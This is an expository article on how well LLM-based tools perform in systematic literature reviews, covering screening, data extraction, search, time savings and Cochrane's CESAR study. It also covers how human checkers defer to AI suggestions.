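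High sensitivity can also come with very low specificity. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme that compared LLM-based systems with completed human reviews. In full-text screening, the systems found at least 99% of eligible articles, but they also kept 78% to 94% of ineligible ones (a specificity of 6% to 22%), because the programme had tuned them to avoid wrong exclusions. Systems tuned this way save almost no reading at that stage. Their accuracy was still 75% to 93%, which is possible only if most of the articles were eligible.

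Results for data extraction vary even more:

- The two-year programme covered 51,352 data points. The systems extracted a median of 92% of the items they should have found, and 98% to 100% of what they extracted was correct. They left out more when a study had many subgroups or non-significant findings.
- *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and an error rate of 5.2%.
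- *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports 72.6% accuracy for GPT-4o on the dataset used to develop the system and 75.3% for o3 on a later one. On an outside dataset GPT-4o reached 96.3%. Performance on numbers was still inadequate, which is a serious weakness because meta-analysis depends on them.

GPT-4o scored 73% on one dataset and 96% on another within a single study. A reported accuracy figure depends as much on what people asked the model to extract as on the model itself. Missing results are also harder to notice than wrong ones, and if non-significant findings go missing more often than significant ones, the pooled estimate will make a treatment look better than it is.

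Software performs worst at searching. Gaelen Adam's *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (2026) summarises 18 studies of AI search tools from a review for a US government health agency. Compared with search strategies written by people, the tools had a median recall of 17% (range 0% to 97%). Classifiers that recognise a study's design, such as a randomised trial, had a median recall of 98%.

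### Tests of newer systems

Most published evaluations describe models that are no longer current. The article by Looareesuwan and colleagues appeared in August 2026, 18 months after the newest model it tested was released. Performance also depends on how difficult the review is, so a newer model does not always do better. For example, GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible records in the review of social gaze by Figalová and colleagues, a smaller share than GPT-4.1 found in the otto-SR tests.

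In November 2026, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested six AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding agents, on several stages of a review. It compared their work with a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The best tool, Codex, found 42 of the 102 articles in its first search, and five tools together found 57. With access through a university library, Codex found 82 articles, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. The tools therefore missed many of the articles because they lacked access to the literature, a problem that a better model would not fix.

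McGuire then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume substantially. The tools found all 18 that did, but also included 40% to 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, judged the syntheses largely accurate but lacking in insight. Some contained misquotations or overstated how far researchers agreed. This was one review in one field and did not test screening against a formal protocol, but full-text screening in the two-year programme also had high sensitivity and poor specificity.

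### Whether missed studies change the conclusions

Sensitivity counts every eligible study equally, so it does not show whether the missed studies mattered to a review's conclusions. Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, looked at what the missed studies contained. They ran the AI reviewer in EasySLR, a web-based screening tool, on the full texts from three completed reviews. The AI reviewer wrongly excluded 13 records (45% of its exclusions) in a review of the economic burden of Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, 14 (12%) in a review of treatments for Still's disease, and 2 (1%) in a review of multiple sclerosis treatments.

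Of these 29 records, 17 were the main publication of a study. Bishop and colleagues judged that 12 of the 17 could have affected the results of their reviews. Some covered a country, patient group, outcome or follow-up time that no other study did, and some contradicted the other studies. The other 12 of the 29 were linked to studies already in the review or reported similar results.

Bishop and colleagues did not recalculate the reviews without the missing studies, so "could have affected" is their judgement. The phrase also covers changes much smaller than a reversed conclusion, such as losing the only data from one country. But their examples suggest that the risk is greatest in small reviews of varied evidence, where each study may contribute something unique. A sensitivity of 95% is less reassuring for those reviews than for a review of many similar trials.

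Manual reviews can also miss studies that matter, either by mistake or because the review is slow and the studies appear after the search. In the otto-SR tests, including additional studies changed whether results were statistically significant in three of the 12 Cochrane reviews. A small change in an estimate can be enough to do this, so the three reviews had not necessarily given wrong advice. Still, the finding weakens the argument that teams should reject a tool simply because it misses some studies.

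### Time saved on a task and on a whole review

The largest claims about speed usually concern single tasks or the time that software takes to run. In *Streamlining Systematic Reviews* (2024), for example, screening for a completed review of vitamin D and falls took 25.5 hours with an LLM-based system, including a manual check of the 78 articles it had kept, compared with 54.7 hours with the established tool Rayyan. The reported reduction from fully manual screening was 95.5%, which implies that manual screening would have taken about 570 hours.

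Times Higher Education reported in December 2026 that a paper from the University of Oxford and Imperial College London suggests AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster but would still need human oversight (*AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’*).

Making one task 20 times faster may shorten a review only modestly. Suppose a review takes 900 hours, including 333 hours for two people to each screen 10,000 titles and abstracts at a minute per record. A tool that makes screening 20 times faster cuts it to about 17 hours and the whole review to 584, so the review is about one and a half times as fast. If the team also spends 150 hours writing and testing the prompt, it loses nearly half of the time saved. Homiar and colleagues needed three months to write and test theirs. A team that updates the same review every year can reuse its prompt, so it has more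 to gain than one doing a single review.

Measurements of whole reviews are rare and show much smaller gains. Leak-Smith's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* describes a comparison of the two methods for producing a rapid evidence review, a shortened form of evidence synthesis. The AI-assisted version took 23% less time, but readers judged it less fluent and it needed more revisions.

Cochrane's own experience has been worse. Its editor-in-chief wrote in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that current tools require long training periods for both the AI and its operator, and that each review has so far taken longer than it would manually. Teams would probably recover some of that time with practice. The editor-in-chief sees more promise in using AI to build shared databases. For example, reviews of malaria treatment in children and in adults could draw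 on one collection of studies that people had already verified, instead of each screening studies and extracting data separately.

Reviewers' time is also hard to measure. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of data extraction within six ongoing reviews. In one, people did all the work. In the other, a version of Anthropic's Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified it. This is closer to normal practice than a test on finished reviews, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. But Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues found it difficult to track consistently how long reviewers spent on each task. Reviewers in a real project stop, return to earlier articles and discuss problems, and a simple timer records little of this.

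### Cochrane's CESAR study

Cochrane has begun a larger comparison under working conditions, called CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods). Reviewers already have many tools, but respondents to the 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite frequently abandoned them, and the main barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, said that Cochrane lacks "the evidence base for a blanket roll-out" of any of them.

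Developers replace their AI models so often that an ordinary evaluation can be out of date when it is published. The CESAR study therefore uses the adaptive platform design from drug trials, as described in its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used this design to test several treatments against one shared control group, dropping those that failed and adding new ones during the trial. CESAR compares AI tools with the usual work by two independent reviewers, and it can add or remove a tool without starting again.

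The study takes place within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, and randomisation decides which tool each review uses. It covers three tasks: title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. For each, it compares people alone with a semi-automated version and a fully automated one. Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, list what the team will measure:

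- accuracy, including recall and precision;
- stability, by running each fully automated task ten times within a day;
- the total time from the start of a task to verified output;
- ease of use, from a standard questionnaire and open questions;
- the number and seriousness of errors, and their effect on meta-analyses and ratings of certainty.

The time measure includes human checking, which many claims about speed leave out. The team will trace errors through to the results, so the error measure should help with the question that Bishop and colleagues could answer only by judgement. An error counts as major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected.

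CESAR also drops a tool from the study if its sensitivity in screening is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of its items contain major errors. These rules, which draw partly on a survey of what users expect, remove only clearly poor tools. For example, a tool that found 27 of 30 eligible studies would stay in, with a sensitivity of 90% and a confidence interval reaching about 97%. The human pairs in the otto-SR tests, at 81.7%, would only just have passed the first limit.

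Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions received in late 2025. Eighteen met the initial requirements, and Cochrane presented the nine with the highest scores to seven volunteers from its joint AI Methods Group. Evidence of validation and alignment with RAISE, an international set of recommendations on responsible AI in evidence synthesis, counted double. Nested Knowledge had the highest RAISE score of the nine, 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below otto-SR, Elicit, ASReview and Loon Lens, which each scored 7. RAISE was only one of the criteria, so Laser AI's lower score does not make the choice wrong. Selection for CESAR also does not mean that a tool is the most accurate available.

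Gartlehner, who leads the study, declares an institutional interest in one of the two tools. Gartlehner is affiliated with RTI International, a research institute that has a partnership with the tool's developer, Nested Knowledge, and bought a stake in the company in 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal relationship with either developer. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, fund the study. The random allocation of tools and the published limits make it harder for such an interest to influence the results, although some decisions, such as whether an error is major, still require judgement.

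Cochrane reports that two author teams have started testing and that five other tools are in reserve, but it has not yet published comparative results. The results will cover updates of existing Cochrane reviews, for which people have already written the criteria and found the earlier studies. At most 15 reviews will be shared between two tools, so the team plans only a descriptive analysis, which could easily miss a small difference in accuracy between a tool and a pair of people.

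## Which review steps depend on human judgement

People who work on reviews disagree about how much of the work software should do. Under the Vienna principles, which researchers in review automation published in 2018, automation may assist with every task in a review. At the other extreme, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, speak for 419 researchers who want generative AI kept out of a whole family of methods. Most people accept automation for some steps and not for others.

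### Rogers's case for keeping synthesis human

Rogers (2024) argues that carefully vetted tools can do much of the searching and screening, but that human judgement and expertise should lead throughout analysis and synthesis. Katja Rogers, a human-computer interaction (HCI) researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made this argument in *The Shiny Scary Future of Automated Research Synthesis in HCI*, a position paper for a 2024 workshop.

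Screening is repetitive and slow, so automating it saves a lot of time. In one of Rogers's reviews, active learning let the team stop screening after about 42% of the records. Rogers adds that HCI reviews often cover only certain journals or years, so they lose less if a tool misses a paper. That reason doesn't apply to a Cochrane review, which aims to find every eligible study. Even in HCI, Rogers wants people to set up the tool, decide the ambiguous records and double-check the results.

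Rogers relies partly on a 2022 overview by Wagner and colleagues, who rated how much each step could gain from automation. They rated interpretive synthesis very low. But they rated the extraction of simple facts, such as sample size, above full-text screening, so their ratings don't cleanly separate screening from all later steps.

Rogers gives two main reasons for having people do the synthesis. The first is accuracy. Synthesis often requires interpretation, nuance and an understanding of context, all of which software handled poorly in early 2024. This reason weakens as models improve. The second is the effect on the field. If tools make shallow, descriptive reviews very easy to produce, researchers may produce many more of them and give up on more complex methods, even if every descriptive review is correct. This second reason assumes that tools remain better at description than at interpretation,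 because researchers would have no reason to prefer shallow reviews if a model did both equally well.

Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* that human understanding should remain a core goal of science. This is another reason for researchers to work through the studies themselves, and it would apply even if a model could synthesise them perfectly. If no researcher did so, the field would have the right answer but nobody who understood the studies behind it.

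Even a perfectly accurate model would need someone to decide what counts as accurate. A model can match a team's intended criteria only if the team has decided what they are, and teams often haven't.

### Screening as interpretation

Screening involves both clerical and interpretive decisions. A decision is clerical if a reviewer can make it just by applying the rules to the text, such as when checking whether an article is in English. It is interpretive if someone must first work out what the rules or the text mean.

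*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines why people and models disagreed about papers in six software engineering reviews. In one review, a researcher had 445 papers on using AI to generate software tests and wanted only studies conducted in "the software industry". A model excluded a study conducted at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that the company is not part of the software industry. The researcher included it, counting any company that develops software as part of the industry.

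Both readings fit the words, so the choice depends on the purpose of the review. The researcher was picking studies to show to people in industry, and those who write software for lorries could presumably use them. In a review of competition among software vendors, the model's reading would be better. Adding "any company that develops software" to the prompt would settle the case of Volvo Trucks, but not that of a hospital whose IT department writes its own booking system, or a university laboratory that tries out its tool on a company's published code. The team will probably not think of such cases until it finds them in the records.

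An undefined term can greatly change which papers a review includes. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as sufficient. If the team had accepted every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini kept, it would have had 228 papers, compared with the researcher's own 33. Instead, it required three models to agree, which left 43. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.13 under the first rule and 0.77 under the second. The team chose the stricter rule partly because it had seen how badly Gemini did, so the 0.77 is somewhat inflated.

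Human teams find the gaps in their criteria in the same way. *Effectiveness of perches in promoting bird-mediated seed dispersal for natural forest regeneration* reports that pairs of reviewers disagreed on as many as 24% of the first 33 full texts. The team then refined its criteria, and disagreement fell below 10%. Some teams plan for this, as in the protocol for *Risk factors for gambling and problem gambling*, where all reviewers first screen the same 100 records. If they disagree because they read the criteria differently, the team can change the wording and log the change.

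But some disagreements that look like matters of interpretation have a factual answer. In *Effectiveness of self-management programmes for athletes with patellofemoral pain syndrome*, two reviewers disagreed about three papers and could not reach agreement in a video call. Four reviewers then reread the articles together and excluded all three, because two were protocols and the third was an unfinished feasibility study. A criterion requiring complete results would have made the decision routine. Models also make plain errors. In another of the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues studied, the criteria covered research on using AI to test software and explicitly ruled out research on testing AI, but the models still included several papers on testing AI.

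### Risk-of-bias assessment as rule-following

Much of risk-of-bias assessment consists of answering set questions, though it seems to need more expertise than screening. Reviewers using Cochrane's tool for randomised trials answer, for example, whether the order of allocation was random, and the tool's guidance gives a suggested rating based on their answers. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* argues that quality appraisal suits automation because it is repetitive and human assessors are prone to bias.

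Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o prompts based on the tool's questions and compared its ratings with those of Cochrane authors for 84 trials. The overall ratings matched for 50 trials, with a kappa of 0.51. Where they differed, it was by only one step on the scale of low risk, some concerns and high risk. Agreement was lowest (0.20) on whether a trial's authors had selected which results to report, which an assessor often can't judge without the trial's original plan.

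Human assessors do not clearly agree with each other any better. Taneri cites one study in which their kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews, and another in which assessment took nearly six hours of staff time per study. Taneri's own sample was narrow, since 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, but otto-SR's developers have since reported much closer agreement with reference ratings with the same assessment tool.

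The low agreement among people could mean that the questions leave room for judgement, or that assessors apply clear rules carelessly. Either way, a team may not need to judge every trial afresh. In the falls review, for example, the team can decide once how to rate trials whose participants report their own falls, perhaps as high risk unless the participants kept a daily diary. A student or a model can then apply the rule to every trial.

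### SciLitBench

Zabaleta and Lin (2026) argue more broadly in *SciLitBench* that, with automation, human judgement "moves upstream rather than disappearing": researchers spend less time on individual papers and more on defining criteria, categories and examples. They support this with a benchmark, published in September 2026, that follows their own review of literature-review automation from screening to data extraction. The review began with 42,981 records and included 888 papers, from which researchers extracted 16,777 pieces of information. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, so that others can rerun the same tests later.

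Clearer instructions improved screening. Stating the inclusion criteria in the prompt raised the average F2 score by 17%, and adding the exclusion criteria brought the gain to 29%. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. For full texts, example decisions worked better when they came with the researcher's reason and a quotation from the paper.

The best arrangement for screening titles and abstracts combined the votes of 15 model set-ups. It kept every eligible record in the test set and reduced human reading by about 90%. But Zabaleta and Lin had chosen it because it achieved perfect recall on those same records. When they applied it to the rest of the collection, it excluded 36,816 records. They checked 500 of these and found 2 that were eligible. At that rate, it would have missed about 147 eligible records, and its recall would be nearer 92%. This estimate is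 imprecise because it rests on two errors, and the true number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to over 500.

In full-text screening, the best model kept every eligible paper in the test set with a precision of 91%. This is only about five percentage points higher than the precision of keeping every paper, because about 86% of the papers in the sample were eligible. When the researchers used the model on the other 812 papers, it excluded only 27.

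Scores for data extraction fell as the information required more interpretation:

| Information to extract | Best score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | 0.97 | Share of papers with the right year |
| Research field | 0.70 | Overlap with the researchers' labels |
| Review step automated | 0.61 | Overlap with the researchers' labels |
| Computational approach | 0.37 | Overlap with the researchers' labels |
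| Evaluation results | 0.30 | Share of the researchers' items found |
| Limitations | 0.25 | Share of the researchers' items found |

Overlap is the number of labels that the model and the researchers both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the researchers gave a paper two labels and the model gave it the same two plus two more, the overlap would be 0.5.

Some models were precise about results and limitations, but only because they extracted very little. Their output would look trustworthy while leaving out most of the evidence. Errors also accumulated across the process. In a trial run on 1,000 papers, Llama 3.3 70B found 97.6% of the relevant ones in the first round of screening, but of the 33 papers that reached data extraction, only 4 had every field extracted correctly.

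The table does not prove that interpretation caused the decline. The three kinds of score are not directly comparable, the models are well behind the best current ones, and there is no human score for comparison. Zabaleta and Lin had the same annotator repeat a sample some weeks later to check that their screening labels were consistent, but they did not have a second expert label all the fields independently. Two experts might disagree about a paper's "computational approach", in which case 0.37 would partly reflect how subjective the categories are. Clerical extraction is not always reliable either. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial on meta-analysis, warns of models that omit outcomes or invent numbers, which can then enter the pooled result unnoticed.

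Zabaleta and Lin's own procedure only partly supports the claim that judgement moves upstream, because they made many decisions in advance but also had to check the models' output. They drafted the extraction categories from 50 papers, had a model go through the collection and suggest which categories to merge or split, and then settled the definitions themselves. They also labelled 2,000 records before using the models for screening, and afterwards checked all 4,165 that the models kept, about 14% of the records.

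### Whether written criteria can replace reading

A review team may find it hard to settle its criteria in advance and leave the reading to a model. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading LLM outputs, participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. The study calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern, but questions how much of it was real refinement and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. That doubt is serious in a systematic review, because a team that changes its criteria after seeing the studies may be clarifying what it meant or fitting the criteria to results it likes.

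In *Should We Collaborate with AI to Conduct Literature Reviews?*, Ngwenyama and Rowe (2024) describe reviewing as an iterative process in which researchers may redefine the scope as they go. They want any AI method to preserve researchers' ability to select, analyse and interpret the literature critically.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* compares eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with seven older ones on 24 reviews. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the newer models averaged 0.365 and the older ones 0.347, and scores varied more between reviews than between models. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have held them back. Refining the criteria of seven reviews improved recall only slightly. The small gain from refinement suggests that the original reviewers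 relied on shared understandings they never wrote down, or that their decisions were inconsistent, in which case no prompt could reproduce them.

Developing good prompts has so far required a fair amount of reading. Homiar and colleagues used 1,045 records, and Hilkenmeier and colleagues used 471. A random sample may also miss important cases. If 20 of the 10,000 falls records concern sheltered housing, which the criteria don't mention, a random sample of 500 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

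Mäntylä and colleagues suggest finding such cases more efficiently by reading the records on which several models disagree, or to which a model gives a middling probability. They have not yet tested how much this helps, and it will not reveal a misreading that all the models share, but these records are the most likely to show people what their criteria leave open. A model also makes it easier to act on what they learn. If a human team changes its definition of "living at home" after 6,000 records, it must go back over them or accept that it applied two different rules. With a model, the team can rerun all 10,000, although it then has to test the new prompt.

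Writing criteria can therefore replace reading most of the records, but only after people have read enough of them to know what they want.

### Reviews in which interpretation is the method

Reviews of qualitative research combine findings from interviews, observation and similar studies, and their methods differ in how much interpretation they require from reviewers. Harden, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe nine approaches in *Selecting a method of synthesis and collecting relevant data*, a draft chapter for the handbook that Cochrane and Campbell are preparing. In meta-aggregation, reviewers list the findings of each study, group similar ones, and turn the groups into recommendations without trying to reinterpret the findings. In meta-ethnography, they work out how the ideas in different studies relate and build a new explanation from them.

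Suppose one interview study finds that older people stop going out after a fall, and another finds that they hide their falls from their children. A meta-aggregation would report both findings. A meta-ethnography might propose that both are ways of protecting one's independence, an idea that neither study contains. The idea would be good if it fitted the studies and helped readers understand them, but the articles would contain no correct answer against which to score a model.

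Pizard and colleagues tried models on both kinds of work in two small trials, run largely by students. In one, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote very good summaries of 12 papers and sorted them reasonably well into categories, but did not identify the need for a category that the human reviewer had added along the way. They did worse at extracting each paper's findings on the limitations of LLMs, and initially listed points that a paper only mentioned. In the other, a thematic synthesis, ChatGPT's themes were relevant but superficial. Pizard and colleagues often thought an output useful until they looked closely, and they conclude that checking a synthesis may take as much effort as doing it by hand.

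*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) reports more favourable results, although it concerns data from health centres rather than published studies. Two researchers each wrote one summary by hand and one with the help of a model's draft. The quality was comparable, and the drafts saved one researcher 30% of the time and the other 55%. They kept most of the model's themes but rewrote them, and judged that the model could not replace their final interpretation, partly because it had kept misplaced material that the researchers moved elsewhere.

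Harden and colleagues find it hard to justify generative AI in qualitative synthesis at present, except to evaluate it, because it lacks validation for this use. Good test results could change their position, but would not resolve the objection from Jowsey and colleagues, who hold that reflexive analysis requires a human being because researchers must examine how their own background and position shape what they see. On that definition, a model cannot do reflexive analysis, however good its themes are.

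The definition shows only that authors should not call a synthesis produced in some other way reflexive, not that such a synthesis would serve readers worse. It is also a weak argument against automating meta-aggregation, which is meant to avoid reinterpretation. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, object that rejecting AI outright could cut qualitative research off from new methods. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the concerns but proposes asking who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. For instance, a researcher who uses a model to find passages that contradict a theme still decides what the theme is.

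### The case for automating more

Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that researchers worry about the risks of using AI tools but often overlook the discoveries they may lose by not using them. University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed literature reviews or derail them entirely?* describes review authors as already struggling to keep up with the growing number of papers. Suppose a falls programme prevents one fall a year for every ten people who attend, and health services would offer it to 60,000 people once a review endorsed it. Each month of delay would then mean about 500 falls that the programme could have prevented. Reading every record by hand would have to prevent a good deal of error to justify that delay. The argument is weaker if most of the delay comes from waiting rather than reading, or if a faster review is more likely to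 endorse a programme that doesn't work.

The human judgement that automation would replace is also less consistent than its defenders tend to assume. In *Artists and eating disorders*, kappa between pairs of reviewers screening titles and abstracts ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.57. Only about half of the records had two screeners, so whether many of the others were kept may have depended on who screened them. Kappa can exaggerate the problem when few records are eligible. For *Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions*, two reviewers agreed on 88% of titles and abstracts, yet kappa was only 0.38. Still, people do overlook plainly relevant studies. Mäntylä and colleagues found a paper that both human screeners had missed and both models had kept.

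A model that applies one interpretation of a criterion throughout would at least treat similar records alike. If that interpretation is wrong, though, the model may repeat the mistake on every similar record, excluding Volvo Trucks and every other manufacturer that writes software. Two people with different interpretations would have noticed that they disagreed.

A written prompt gives outsiders a better chance of finding such a mistake. Anyone can see that a published prompt does not define "software industry", whereas a student's reasons for excluding the 400th record may never have been written down. The prompt alone is not enough, because different models apply the same criterion differently and companies change their models without always telling users. If the team also publishes the model version and the decision on each record, a critic who thinks Volvo Trucks belongs in the review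 can change the definition, run the screening again and see which excluded studies are now included.

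## Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Many review tools have a model suggest decisions and a person make the final ones. *AISysRev* (2025) describes a tool that can show a screener each paper alongside recommendations from several LLMs. *TiAb Review Plugin* describes a browser plugin that shows the model's estimated probability of inclusion, its reasons and highlighted passages next to the title and abstract. This helps a reviewer understand the model's suggestion, but the reviewer also sees it before forming an opinion.

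People in this position are prone to automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found among clinicians using decision-support software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that the fluent, confident text of generative models makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) draws on older research about people who check others' coding of survey answers. These checkers try to save effort, rely on rules of thumb, defer to sources they like or trust, and assume that a suggestion has some logic behind it. A screener who has just seen 300 sensible exclusions may have all four reasons to accept the next one.

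### What a second reader adds

Suppose a model misses 5% of eligible studies and a person working alone misses 13%, as single screeners did in the 2020 trial. The person screens every record without seeing the model's answers, and the team keeps any record that either of them kept. It then loses a study only if both miss it. If m is the model's miss rate and h is the person's:

share missed = m × h = 5% × 13% = 0.65%

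This assumes that their errors are unrelated, meaning the person is no more likely to miss a study the model missed than any other study.

Now suppose the person sees the model's verdict first. The result then depends on c, the share of the model's wrong exclusions that the person overturns. If c is one in five:

share missed = m × (1 − c) = 5% × 80% = 4%

The 4% figure also holds only if the person never excludes eligible studies that the model kept. If the person excluded 2% of those, the team would miss 5.9% of eligible studies in all, more than if the model had screened alone.

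| Who screens | Eligible studies missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 13% |
| The model | 5% |
| The model, then a person who sees its verdicts and overturns one wrong exclusion in five | 4% |
| Two people independently, as measured in the 2020 trial | About 3% |
| The model and a person independently, with unrelated errors | 0.65% |

In the review with 10,000 records and 100 eligible studies, the person catches on average more than four of the five studies the model missed if they work independently, but only one if they see the model's verdicts first. They spend about 167 hours reading either way.

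In practice, errors overlap. Pairs missed about 3% in the 2020 trial, so the second person must have missed nearly a quarter of the studies that the first had missed. The same overlap between a person and a model would raise the 0.65% to about 1.2%, still well below 4%.

A team can't judge how well a person is checking the model's exclusions by how often the person agrees with them. If the person agrees with nearly all of them, the model may be very accurate or the person may be deferring to it. Beck and colleagues raise the same problem with studies that judge the quality of AI-assisted labelling by how often people agree with each other, because people who have all seen the same suggestion may all accept the same error.

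### Experiments on screening and data extraction

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint from Utrecht University, tested how AI verdicts affect abstract screening. The researchers randomly assigned 977 people to see AI approvals, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each person judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with no journal. The participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. In all three samples, people's decisions shifted towards the AI's verdict, an effect the researchers describe as strong. The journal's prestige had little influence, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when the journal was prestigious.

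Because one group saw no AI input, the experiment shows that the verdicts themselves changed people's decisions. This supports the idea that people who see a verdict don't judge independently of it. They may not decide worse with a real tool, though, because approvals push people to include relevant abstracts as well as irrelevant ones, so the harm depends on how often the tool is wrong. The tool in the experiment also approved everything, while a real screening tool rejects most records, so the experiment doesn't give a realistic value for c.

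A tool can also influence people without recommending a decision. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports a concern that a record's position in a ranked list may affect whether reviewers include it. A screener near the bottom of the list knows that the software has ranked those records as the least likely to be relevant.

Beck and colleagues ran a larger experiment on checking extracted data. They recruited 2,784 people online to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors, which they modelled on ones that LLMs make. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored only the last seven. The suggested figure was wrong for four of those seven, so someone who accepted every suggestion would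 have been right 43% of the time. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time.

How often they caught an error depended on what kind it was:

| Error in the suggested figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| A number that the task's rules did not allow | 31% |

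People can find a garbled number by comparing it with the table, but they have to understand the rules to find a number that breaks them. Similarly, a reviewer can spot a wrong sample size by looking at the article, but has to think about what a criterion is for to notice that a model has wrongly excluded Volvo Trucks from "the software industry". If a model wrongly excluded 5% of eligible studies and people caught 82% of those mistakes, the team would miss 0.9% of eligible studies. If people caught only 31%, the team would miss about 3.5%.

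These catch rates don't measure automation bias alone, because nobody in the experiment worked without AI suggestions. People might have made many of the same mistakes if they had extracted the figures themselves. The results for one table support this explanation. The AI's suggested figure was correct, but recognizing this required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. Only 21% of people accepted the figure, and the other 79% can't have been deferring to the AI.

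Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions at random. Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants missed more errors, which Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The other two conditions made no clear difference to accuracy. One was whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and the other was whether the most accurate 10% were offered a £0.75 bonus.

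The small effect of extra work could still be important in screening. If a reviewer accepts a model's exclusion, the record needs no more attention, but if the reviewer overturns it, somebody has to find the article and read it. A tired reviewer therefore has more reason to accept a wrong exclusion than a wrong inclusion.

About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about AI a week or more before the task. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, and this attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason. If the pattern holds among reviewers, the person most eager to try a tool may not be the best person to check its output.

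### Whether professionals do better

Professionals might check more carefully than online workers, who have little training and little at stake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on marking, a task they know well. Each teacher saw an exercise in a suitable subject, a list stating which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one correct answer and deserved 2.

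Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if it came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

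A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers corrected only about half of the error on average, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Some may have disagreed with the marking scheme, and no group marked the exercise without a suggested mark. Still, the result suggests that people defer to other people's judgements too, and that the AI label made them defer moderately more.

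Wrongly excluding a record in screening is similar to giving too harsh a mark, the kind of error for which the AI label mattered. The similarity is loose, because a screener has to either keep or exclude a record, while a mark can change by a point or two.

The teachers deferred to AI even though they rated it less able and less fair than a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found that sceptics caught more errors. Both findings can be true, because a group may distrust AI and still defer to it while its most sceptical members defer least.

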